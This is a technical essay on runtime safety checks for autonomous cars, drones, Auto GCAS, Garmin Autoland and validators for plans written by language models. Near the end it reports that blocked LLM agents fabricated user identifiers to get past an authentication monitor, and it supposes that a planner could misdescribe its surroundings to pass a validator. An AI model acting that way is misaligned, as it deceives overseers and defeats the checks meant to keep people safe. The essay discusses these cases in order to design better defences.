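If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the prediction contains no occupancy set for that person and the check may approve a trajectory that hits them. Pek partly addresses this by adding imaginary road users at the edge of what the sensors can see, so that the car is ready for someone to appear from there. That doesn't help when the software fails to recognise an object in plain view. Certified Control would help, but it requires a second way of interpreting the sensor data.

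Even for objects that the car detects, the proof requires error ranges that always contain the true value. In the prototype, Pek derived these ranges from standard deviations estimated by a statistical filter. If errors follow a normal distribution and a range extends one standard deviation either way, the true value lies outside it about a third of the time. Wider ranges would be safer but would enlarge every occupancy set, so the car would reject more plans.

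Other drivers may break the law, so Pek guarantees only *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others behave lawfully. A much stronger guarantee would be impossible. An oncoming car 3 metres to the side, turning with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², could be in the autonomous car's lane in about 1.2 seconds. No manoeuvre protects against that on a narrow road, and even a parked car can be hit. If the program's predictions included such swerves, it would reject every plan on a two-way street.

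Between these extremes, engineers can drop particular rules when they have a reason to. In one of the Munich recordings, a man looking at his phone walked into the road. One of the prediction's rules forbade this, so Pek removed it for him in advance, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate program could make such decisions. The safety of careless pedestrians would then depend on how well that program recognises them, which the proof doesn't cover. A regulator might reasonably prefer to assume that any pedestrian near the kerb could step out, and accept slower cars.

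### Nowhere to stop in the air

A car can usually reach an invariably safe state within seconds by stopping. Pek's program makes sure the car doesn't stop in the middle of a junction. A drone has no such state in the air, because hovering uses up the battery, so each of its fail-safe trajectories has to end on the ground.

The inductive argument can still work if the drone always keeps enough charge to land. With the figures used so far, flying on five motors takes 35 watt-hours per kilometre and the descent takes 4. The drone would accept the next leg of the inspection only if it could still reach the gravel yard from the end of that leg with one motor gone. Suppose it is 0.5 kilometres from the yard with 26 watt-hours left and all six motors running. Landing from there on five motors would take 21.5, so it is safe for now. The next leg would take it 100 metres further away and use 2 watt-hours,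 leaving 24, but landing from 0.6 kilometres would take 25. The drone therefore rejects the leg and turns back, although nothing has failed yet.

People on the ground are a harder problem. A car's emergency stop takes a few seconds, so a pedestrian can't get far in that time. The flight to the yard takes just over a minute, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 metres a second to cover 94 metres. A prediction that allowed for everyone's possible movements would rule out the yard whenever anybody was within that distance, which in a town is nearly always. The engineers could choose landing sites with a locked fence, and the prediction could then leave out anyone outside it. Otherwise the drone has to check the site again as it descends, and keep enough charge to fly to another if somebody is there.

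## Auto GCAS and Autoland: emergency systems in service

Two systems in everyday use already choose and carry out an aircraft's response to an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters up before they hit the ground. Garmin's Autoland takes over a small passenger aircraft when the pilot stops responding, picks an airport, flies there and lands. These aircraft normally have a pilot, unlike the drone at the chimney, but the developers still had to persuade an authority to let software take the controls.

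### One manoeuvre, as late as possible

The F-16's system has a single escape manoeuvre. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the ground ahead is clear. While the pilot flies, a computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre started now. It compares the path with a terrain map stored on board and adds a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's measured position. The system takes control only when the path is about to stop clearing the ground by that margin.

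The height needed for the recovery depends mostly on speed. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. At speed *v* and dive angle γ, the pull-up loses a height of roughly

*h* = *v*² (1 − cos γ) / 39

In one rescue described on the military pilots' blog Fighter Sweep, a student's jet was at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or 335 metres a second, when the recovery began. If it was diving at 50 degrees, it lost about 1,000 metres of height during the pull-up alone. At half the speed, it would have lost a quarter of that. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery.

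An F-16 needs only one escape manoeuvre because it can outclimb nearly any hill, but a small drone often can't. When NASA adapted the system to a small unmanned aircraft, engineers added escape turns to the left and right, and the software did not act until only one of the three paths was still open.

### Avoiding the collision comes third

The Auto GCAS developers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose.

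Auto GCAS can move the controls, so it could also cause a crash, and it must not intervene when its data look unreliable. Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would start switching the system off if it pulled up early during an attack run. It therefore waits until the last moment to act. According to Defence Blog, it works in the background without any action by the pilot, who can override it.

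Pek's car, by contrast, carries out its fail-safe manoeuvre if its measurements are too uncertain to verify a new plan. The F-16's software does not intervene when its data are uncertain, because a pilot is usually flying competently. The drone at the chimney has no pilot to leave in charge, so its designers can't treat doing nothing as the safe response to bad data.

### Accepted by its owner

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research by the company, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Flight tests on a modified F-16 began in 2009. Air Combat Command reports that the testing, which ended in autumn 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

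If those pull-ups were independent trials, they would give 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560. That is a much weaker guarantee than one failure in a billion, but the system acts only when a crash is seconds away, so even with one failure in 560 it would save nearly everyone. This figure doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt normal flying. Engineers can measure that only by flying many hours in which the system should do nothing.

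AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may now be higher. One survivor was a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness under high g-forces. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The count of rescues is better evidence than that estimate because each rescue involved a real aircraft heading for the ground.

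No independent body certified Auto GCAS on the F-16, because the US Air Force decides for itself whether its aircraft are fit to fly. It owned the jets, employed the pilots and bore the consequences of any mistake. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system won approval on a researcher's calculation that each dollar spent on it would preserve 65 dollars' worth of aircraft, besides saving lives. A civil regulator has to find that a system complies with published rules, however much money it would save. The F-16's record is strong evidence that a simple, late-acting guard works, but a civil applicant can't cite it as a precedent.

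### How Autoland decides that nobody is flying

Autoland did go through civil certification, beginning with the Piper M600 in May 2020. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways in which it can start:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If not, it takes over.
- After a loss of cabin pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode brings the aircraft down to thicker air. Autoland then checks for a response and takes over if there is none.

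*Emergency autoland system* (Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues, 2021), a patent assigned to Garmin, describes a possible way to check whether a pilot is awake. The screen shows a message such as "Awake?" for the pilot to dismiss. If nobody dismisses it within a set time, between half a second and two minutes, the system may try sounds or vibration before it takes control. A patent covers many possible versions of an invention, so these details may differ from the certified product.

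The software can't observe whether the pilot is unconscious, so it infers this when the pilot doesn't respond or somebody presses the button. Waiting longer for a response would reduce false alarms but delay the takeover when the pilot is unconscious.

### Ranking the runways

Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, that after Autoland takes over, it considers suitable airports within 200 nautical miles and the destination in the flight plan. Each must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation. Haskins and colleagues also exclude heliports, airports without a hard runway, and airports with unfavourable weather.

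In the patent, the software then gives each runway a merit *M* between −1 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as length, weather and travel time. A negative merit means that the attribute is outside its limits. Each attribute has a weight *K*, and the total for a runway is Σ(*K* × *M*). If any merit is negative, the software subtracts a penalty equal to Σ*K*, the highest total possible. An example with invented figures shows the effect:

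| Attribute | Weight | Nearby strip | Regional airport | Large airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway length | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weather | 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Travel time | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Control tower | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.5 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Penalty | | none | none | −10 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 7.2 | −5.0 |

The aircraft goes to the regional airport. A certifier can prove in two lines that the software never picks a runway outside its limits when one within all its limits is available. A runway within all its limits has no negative merits, so its total can't be negative. A runway with a negative merit has a weighted sum below 10, so the penalty always makes its total negative.

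The ranking works less well when every runway is outside its limits, as it might be if a storm covered the whole region. A long, nearby runway with a tower has the worst possible weather, with a merit of −1, and scores 1.0 on everything else. Its total is 2 − 10 = −8. A short, distant strip with no tower has weather only just outside the limits. Its merits are 0.1 for length, −0.1 for weather, 0.1 for travel time and 0 for the missing tower, and its total is −9.9. The software would fly the aircraft into the worst of the storm because the runway there is long and close. Different weights, or a rule that compares the worst violations first, could prevent this. The certified version may already handle such cases, but a certifier can check a written formula for problems of this kind.

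Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports that each aircraft manufacturer sets the weights to suit its own aircraft, and that the ranking takes at most 0.8 seconds. Garmin's test pilots reviewed the system's choices until they agreed with them. As with any test modelled on a pilot's examination, their agreement on the cases they reviewed doesn't guarantee that they would agree with its choices in other cases.

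The system described in the patent estimates how long the aircraft can stay in the air by dividing the fuel on board by the current fuel flow. But during an emergency descent the engines may be nearly idle, so the fuel flow is low and the estimate is too long.

### A route around terrain and weather

The route is the part of the plan that the software has to work out for itself. In the patent, it starts with a direct line from the aircraft to the *approach fix*, the point where the final approach begins. It then adds waypoints to avoid terrain, obstacles and bad weather, and sets a minimum altitude for each leg of the route. One version requires 1,000 feet above the highest ground and never makes the aircraft climb again once it has started down. A short loop that works backwards from the approach fix is enough:

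```
level = altitude of the approach fix
for each leg, from the last to the first:
    level = max(level, highest ground on this leg + 1000)
    minimum altitude of this leg = level
```

Suppose the highest ground on four successive legs is at 5,000, 2,500, 3,200 and 1,500 feet, and the approach fix is at 3,000 feet. The minimum altitudes are then 6,000, 4,200, 4,200 and 3,000 feet. The second leg alone would need only 3,500 feet, but descending that far would force the aircraft to climb for the third. If the aircraft reaches the approach fix too high, it circles there to lose altitude.

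Haskins and colleagues suggest ruling out a runway if the route to it passes within two to four miles of a severe storm, and marking it down if the route passes within five to fifteen. If no route meets these limits, the software relaxes them until one does. The engineers have therefore decided in advance that the software may relax the weather limits, which is sensible because an aircraft may survive a storm. Fisher and colleagues assign this sort of decision to a pilot's principles.

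The last part of the flight follows the published approach, which people have designed and checked for obstacles, so the software never has to plan its own path close to the ground. It raises the nose in the last few seconds before touchdown, then brakes the aircraft to a stop and shuts down the engines.

### What Autoland leaves to other people

The FAA's notice to pilots also lists what the system doesn't do. It doesn't read notices about closed or shortened runways, and it can't detect other aircraft, or people and vehicles on the runway. It may land against the direction of traffic, and it doesn't change its route when a controller asks. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. The Air Current, an aviation news service, adds that it can't break off a landing and try again.

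The software can't detect a lorry on the runway, so it relies on others to keep the way clear and broadcasts its plans to them by radio. After its first distress call, it waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft, then announces the airport, the runway and the time left. The messages are fixed sentences with blanks for these details. They matter to safety as much as the route does, because they are the only protection against a collision with something the software can't detect.

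Autoland's environment model includes other aircraft and vehicles, along with the assumption that people will get out of the way after a warning. That assumption is reasonable at an airport with a control tower, which is one reason to give towers a high merit. It is less certain at a quiet airfield, where someone without a radio may be mowing the grass.

### Approval for emergencies only

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades. Their automatic landing systems need two or three copies of important equipment, and suitable ground equipment at the airport, because airlines use them for ordinary flights. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would have made Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. Garmin argued that Autoland could be less reliable than that, since a flight without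 a working pilot will probably end in a crash anyway. The FAA and EASA broadly agreed.

As an invented example, if pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours and Autoland then fails once in a thousand attempts, the combination causes one crash in a billion flight hours, a rate that is low mainly because incapacitation is rare.

The argument covers only failures to rescue. Autoland could also cause an accident by taking over from a healthy pilot just before touchdown, so a certifier needs separate evidence about unwanted activations. The F-16's "do no harm" principle addresses the same kind of risk. A conscious pilot can switch Autoland off, which reduces the risk considerably.

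Straub wouldn't tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed, or the assurance level of the Autoland software. The FAA didn't give specifics either, but said it had certified the system for emergencies in which pilots can't operate the aircraft. Without the assurance level, outsiders can't judge how much of DO-178C the team had to satisfy, or whether the route planner needed as much evidence as the landing controls. The flight manual for the King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

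The same argument doesn't apply to a system for everyday flying. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot to fly a Cessna Caravan through every phase of flight. According to The Air Current, the company is designing it to meet the full requirements for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing.

### Two conscious pilots near Denver

Autoland made its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025, in a 1984 King Air B200. A workshop had installed the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Two pilots were flying the aircraft from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers.

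Thurber quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A synthetic voice on the tower frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes.

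Both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on and watch it. According to the operator, they did so because they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft, didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and couldn't switch off only some of Autoland's functions. They were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

Another pilot in the area heard one of them on the emergency frequency, reporting the loss of pressure through what sounded like an oxygen mask. They couldn't change to another frequency without cancelling Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as if it had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and stopped other traffic. It landed safely at about 2.20 pm and flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

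AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA opened an investigation and that the National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to open one. Neither seems to have published a finding since, so the account of what happened on board comes mainly from the operator, which has an interest in defending its pilots' decision.

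The landing was also the only recorded real-world activation by October 2026. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system by then. One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only a success rate below 5 per cent. The case for Autoland still rests mainly on its tests and analysis.

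### Acting correctly on a wrong belief

Autoland acted on the false belief that the pilots were incapacitated, but it did what it should do when they are. It therefore behaved properly by the standard that Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply to agents.

The mistake did little harm because the plan suited both situations. An aircraft with no cabin pressure should descend and land soon, whoever is flying it. If the software can't tell which of two situations it is in, a plan that is acceptable in both is safer than one that is excellent in one but disastrous in the other. The drone could apply the same rule by choosing a site it can reach whether it uses 35 or 47 watt-hours per kilometre.

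The radio messages were less robust because they gave controllers false information that was hard to check. The software had detected only a lack of response, but it broadcast a cause for it. "No response from the pilot" would have been closer to the evidence, and controllers would probably still have cleared the runway.

A voice on the radio wouldn't have corrected the belief, because Garmin expected passengers to talk to controllers during an activation. The designers had pictured frightened passengers, so they built screens that keep people's hands away from the flight controls. Straub told The Air Current that they had designed the system to work if the crew could do nothing. They had thought less about what a healthy pilot would want, such as a choice of radio frequency. The King Air manual doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around, which a pilot watching it would need to know. If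 a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the two pilots might have waited for the aircraft to climb away until it was too late to take over.

This gap was in the certification case as well as the software. The safety argument assumed an incapacitated crew, but the first crew to use the system in service, within seven years of its approval, was not incapacitated. Garmin has said it is learning from the event. A runtime monitor could check this assumption only if it had some sign of a capable pilot, such as a reply to a second "Awake?" message that a pilot could answer without switching Autoland off.

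### How much of each plan is new

Auto GCAS does very little planning in flight. It always responds by rolling upright and pulling up, and it determines only when to do so. The software predicts a new path many times a minute, but each prediction is for the same stored manoeuvre from a different starting point. Engineers can test that manoeuvre across the range of speeds and dive angles, as they did in the 1,670 pull-ups.

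Autoland fills in a template: fly to an approach fix, circle if necessary, follow the published approach, land and stop. The software chooses the airport and runway from a stored list and computes the waypoints and altitudes on the way. The route may be new, so it is more fully a runtime-generated plan than an F-16's pull-up. But the new part lies well above the ground, where flying ten extra miles does no harm, and the dangerous part near the runway follows a procedure that existed before take-off.

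This division probably made approval easier, although neither regulator has said so. Engineers could test the landing controls as they would test any autopilot, check the route against simple rules about height and distance, and ask pilots whether the choice of airport was reasonable. They didn't have to show that a general planner would always return a good sequence of actions, because the sequence never changes. The drawback is that Autoland can't land in an empty field or go around when something blocks the runway, even when a human pilot would.

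A designer could build the same kind of template for the drone, with a few surveyed landing sites, a tested approach to each, and software that picks one and finds a route to it. However, the drone has to compensate for a failed motor, while both existing systems compensate for a failed pilot and assume that the aircraft still works. Auto GCAS needs an F-16 that can pull 5 g, and Franklin warns that Autoland may not function if the aircraft has mechanical problems.

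The drone's engineers would also find it harder to argue for lower reliability. If each of the drone's six motors fails once in 10,000 hours, the drone has a motor failure about every 1,700 hours, 600 times as often as the invented rate for incapacitated pilots. For the drone to crash no more than once in a billion hours, its emergency landing could fail only once in about 600,000 attempts, compared with once in a thousand for Autoland.

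## Plans written by language models

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that a generative model had produced on Earth. JPL's rover planners normally study the terrain and mark out the route themselves, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, according to JPL, Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

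JPL's engineers ran the resulting drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. That is narrower than showing that the route was safe, since a simulated rover won't get stuck in sand that is missing from the terrain data. JPL's account mentions no approval from outside the mission.

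This case was easy because the engineers could take their time, the rover could stop if something looked wrong, and its own navigation software still chose the exact path between waypoints. But in every system below, as in this one, a language model proposes a plan and the evidence that the plan is acceptable comes from another source.

### What the model adds and what it lacks

Suppose a drone over a factory chimney loses a motor, and the gatekeeper radios that a delivery has just blocked the gravel yard but the football pitch next door is empty. A language model can read this message and write a plan to fly to the pitch, whereas a classical planner can't use the message until somebody turns it into propositions.

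A correct search-based planner returns only plans that are valid in its domain model. A language model produces a plan by generating likely text, which doesn't ensure that the plan is valid. A fluent plan for a drone could, for example, include a step that the drone doesn't have enough charge to complete.

An outside check can supply the missing evidence, but only about actions and places in its model. If the football pitch isn't in the model, the validator has to reject the plan unless someone adds the pitch first. The checks of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they handle missing actions and places, and in how much of their own input comes from a language model.

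### SafeGate: a contract for each command

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, a safety layer for household robots that take commands in ordinary English. SafeGate is designed to decide first whether the robot should attempt a command, and then whether the plan for it is safe.

1. A language model lists the hazards. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving, and looks each time for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards.
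2. The system matches each hazard to a template that people wrote, drawing on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.
3. A fixed program rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. It asks the user if a hazard has no template or if important information is missing. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. For an authorised command, the system combines the conditions in the templates into a *task safety contract*.
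5. A planner writes a plan, and a verifier checks the plan against the contract.
6. During execution, a monitor checks the same contract and halts the robot at any violation.

A contract consists of invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold just before particular actions; and abort conditions, which describe dangers that must never occur. The verifier executes the plan symbolically, computing the state after each action much as a plan validator does. It tracks where the robot is, what the robot holds, which objects are hot or sharp, and how far away people are.

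Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee from the kitchen to the living room. One invariant requires at least a metre between any child and a hot object in the robot's hand. The plan goes through the hall, where a toddler is playing, and in the computed state after `drive(hall)`, the child is 0.8 metres from the cup. The verifier rejects the plan and identifies that step, so the planner can try a route through the dining room. If several repairs fail, the system rejects the command.

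Within the model, this proves that the plan keeps its contract. But the contract covers only hazards that the language model listed in step 1. If the language model didn't list the danger of a child near hot coffee, no template would supply the invariant, and the fixed program would authorise whatever its other rules didn't stop. Users can also end up writing safety rules themselves, because SafeGate prompts them to create a template when it finds a hazard that the library doesn't cover.

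Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps on 230 written commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models used alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots' tasks against explicit constraints.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
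| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot ask |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of authorising commands like these is below about 3 per cent. The percentages in the last column imply that there were also 46 ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask a question. SafeGate did so for only 13 of them. Obi and colleagues describe this as selective behaviour and say that it needs more work. The column for unsafe commands doesn't include the other 33, so the zero there doesn't show that SafeGate handled them safely.

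None of these figures concerns the plan check in step 5. In a further 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked every hazardous command, so no plan went ahead there either. Tests with a physical robot included contracts, plan checks and monitoring, but the published results describe them only in words. The plan check therefore has the least supporting evidence, although it is the part of SafeGate most relevant to plans made during operation.

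### SafeInferCom: a validator that interrupts

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that such a model sometimes reaches a valid plan, keeps reasoning and replaces it with an invalid one. Their program runs the plan validator VAL while the model is still writing.

The program scans the model's reasoning for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction. When one appears, the program saves the model's state and has the model write down, on a side branch, the plan implied by its reasoning so far. VAL checks that plan. If it is valid, the program stops the model and returns the plan. If it is sound so far but incomplete, the model resumes reasoning from the saved state. If a step breaks a precondition, the program adds VAL's error report to the reasoning. If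 the same error persists for three checks in a row, the program tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of one model family on 500 problems from five standard planning domains. The table gives the percentage of problems that ended with a valid plan.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no validator | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
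| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0 | 60.0 | 88.6 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

The second row shows how often the models discarded a valid plan. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, the largest model failed on 32 of 100 problems, and in 27 of those failures it had a valid plan at an earlier checkpoint. Without intervention, the models had on average, by the next checkpoint, revised fewer than 37 per cent of the plans that contained an illegal step.

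These percentages measure how often the model finds a plan, not how often an approved plan is wrong. Every approved plan has passed VAL. The extraction step agreed with human annotators at 87.5 per cent of 128 checkpoints, but its mistakes can't cause a wrong approval because the program returns exactly the plan that VAL checked. An approved plan could still be wrong if there is an error in the task description or in VAL itself, like the one that Abdulaziz and Lammich found, so a verified validator would be the better choice here.

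Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500 problems. These results give engineers no reason to use a language model when they already have a complete model, which VAL needs anyway. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are more flexible about how people state a task, and that some environments have a validator but no ready-made planner. In one such environment, the household simulator VirtualHome, SafeInferCom and extra rounds raised the largest model's success rate from 34 to 61 per cent.

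Planning time is also an obstacle for the drone. With SafeInferCom, the largest model took an average of 130 seconds per problem on a data-centre graphics processor, and one problem in twenty took about six minutes or more. The drone's plan for reaching the gravel yard goes out of date after 30 seconds of hovering, so a language model of this kind would have to prepare its emergency plans before the motor fails.

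### GARV: the route inside an action

A validator or monitor checks a plan as a list of actions, and one action can involve a lot of movement that the list doesn't specify. Suppose the drone must never fly over the motorway, and its plan contains `fly_to(gravel_yard)`. No action in the plan mentions the motorway, so the monitor accepts the plan even if the navigation software then flies the drone over the motorway.

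Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, close this gap with a map and an *action contract*. The map is a graph of places and the connections between them. The action contract lists, for each action and starting place, every route that the navigation software might take. GARV then explores combinations (*v*, *q*, *i*), where *v* is the robot's place, *q* is the state of the monitor for the safety rule, and *i* is the action it is carrying out. With |*V*| places, |*Q*| monitor states and *m* actions, there are at most

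|*V*| × |*Q*| × (*m* + 1)

combinations. A map of 100 places, a monitor with two states and a four-step plan give 1,000, which a computer can search in milliseconds.

GARV issues a certificate if no combination breaks the rule and the plan can finish. If a combination does break the rule, GARV returns the offending route. It can also search for the most efficient safe route, though this helps only if the navigation software will follow it.

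Das and colleagues prove that a certified plan obeys the rule on every route the contract allows, which is a stronger guarantee than checking only the expected route. In one test case, two routes to the goal were equally short, but only one was safe. GARV refused a certificate because the contract allowed both, even though the robot usually chose the safe one. The proof assumes that the contract includes everything the robot could do and that the monitor recognises every violation. The guarantee would no longer hold if the map omitted a road or an action had an undocumented side effect.

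The first test used 28 designed cases. An ordinary monitor accepted all 12 plans with a hidden hazard, and GARV exposed the hazard in each. GARV also gave the right answer for the 14 safe plans and the two openly unsafe ones. These results show that the method works as designed, but they don't measure how often real plans hide a hazard.

In a further 14 cases, the language-model planner SPINE wrote the plans and RoboGuard checked them. RoboGuard had the correct formal rule every time, but it passed two plans whose routes went through a forbidden construction area. In five other cases, it produced no verdict because SPINE wrote the `inspect` action in a format that RoboGuard's checker couldn't read. A correct rule is therefore of little use unless the planner and the checker define actions the same way.

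Engineers may not need GARV for a simple forbidden area. In all 90 tests on larger maps, deleting the forbidden place and searching for the shortest remaining route worked just as well. GARV's search is useful for rules that depend on history, such as "enter this area only after visiting the checkpoint". All the tests ran offline, without a robot.

### RepV: a verdict with a probability

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) deals with rules that nobody has formalised. A language model reads a plan and a rule in English, judges whether the plan complies, and explains its judgement. RepV then estimates whether that judgement is right.

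Yang and colleagues trained RepV on 400 driving plans and 15 rules that also had formal versions, so a model checker could establish the correct verdicts. A small neural network learned to turn each plan and its explanation into a point in a ten-dimensional space, with the language model's right verdicts in one cluster and its wrong verdicts in another. If the point for a new plan is closer to the cluster of wrong verdicts, RepV reverses the language model's verdict.

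The probability comes from another 400 examples. RepV measures the distance *d* from the new point to the centre of the nearer cluster, and computes

P(point belongs to this cluster | its distance from the centre is at most *d*)

If 200 of the examples lie within that distance and 194 of them belong to the cluster, the answer is 97 per cent.

In one case, the language model wrongly classified a plan for crossing a junction as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The point representing this verdict was closer to the centre of the wrong verdicts (1.10 units) than to the centre of the right ones (1.25 units). RepV gave a 97.1 per cent probability that the verdict was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied with the rule.

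That figure looks too high for a point nearly halfway between the clusters. The formula averages over all the points within distance *d*, including the clear cases close to the centre, whereas the new point is at the edge. In the example with 200 points, five of the six exceptions might be among the outermost 20. A plan at that distance would then have a 75 per cent chance of belonging to the cluster, but RepV would still report 97 per cent.

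The probability also assumes that new plans resemble the calibration examples, and a plan for an unforeseen emergency may not. RepV was right about at least 95 per cent of plan–rule pairs for the driving simulator and a similar ground robot, and at least 90 per cent for a walking robot and a drone. The figures for the walking robot and the drone were measured on 200 pairs each and do not guarantee the same accuracy on other plans. An error rate of up to one in ten is far too high for an aircraft's only safety check, though RepV could help to decide when to ask a person.

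### What the language model still supplies

Three of these checks give a proof or something close to one, and RepV gives a probability. Each result depends on inputs, some of which also come from a language model.

| Check | What a pass means | What people supply | What a language model supplies, besides the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate's plan check | The plan keeps its contract | Hazard templates and a model of the actions | The list of hazards |
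| SafeInferCom | The plan is executable and reaches the goal, if VAL is correct | The planning model and the goal | Nothing in the planning tests; the starting state in a robot-arm demonstration |
| GARV | No permitted route breaks the rule | The map and the action contract | The formal rule, in the tests with RoboGuard |
| RepV | The verdict is probably right | Formal rules for training and calibration | The first verdict and its explanation |

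A certifier should check the last column most carefully, because a mistake there can pass the check unnoticed. There is some evidence that language models exploit such mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with software agents that carry out transactions for users. A monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. Blocked agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication step. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from one study of two models.

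A robot could fail in a similar way if the language model that writes its plans also describes its surroundings to the validator. If the validator rejects a landing because the yard isn't clear, the model may describe the yard as clear on its next attempt. The validator should therefore receive the facts through software that the planner can't influence.

### A rule that lost its brackets

Every proof above needs a formal rule or goal, but people usually state rules and goals in English. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark on which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations meant the same as the original description. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better. On a different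 benchmark, for temporal logic, a tool called NL2Spec was right 44.4 per cent of the time by itself and 86.1 per cent when a person helped resolve ambiguities.

The danger lies in translations that are grammatical but wrong. *RepV* happens to contain a good example. It gives the formal version of "Yield to pedestrian" without brackets, which in the notation used for the Mars rover, with ○ for "at the next moment", is

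□ pedestrian → ○ ¬publish_velocity

The intended meaning is surely that whenever there is a pedestrian, the robot doesn't send a driving command at the next moment:

□ (pedestrian → ○ ¬publish_velocity)

By the usual convention, the box in the first formula applies only to the word "pedestrian". The formula then means "if there is a pedestrian at every moment, the robot doesn't drive at the second moment". Consider a robot that does this:

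| Moment | Pedestrian in view | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | driving |
| 2 | yes | driving |
| 3 | no | driving |

The robot drives on with a pedestrian in front of it, which breaks the intended rule at moment 2. But there is no pedestrian at moment 3, so the "if" part of the unbracketed formula is false and the formula is true. A model checker would correctly report that the plan satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues may have left out the brackets only in print, but a language model could easily make the same mistake, and no grammar check would catch it.

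Dantas and colleagues suggest producing two translations and having a program search for a behaviour that satisfies one but not the other. The table above shows such a behaviour. Somebody who can't read temporal logic could see from it at once which translation is wrong. This doesn't help when both translations share a mistake. Even the bracketed formula allows the robot to stop in the middle of the crossing and stay there, which would not count as yielding.

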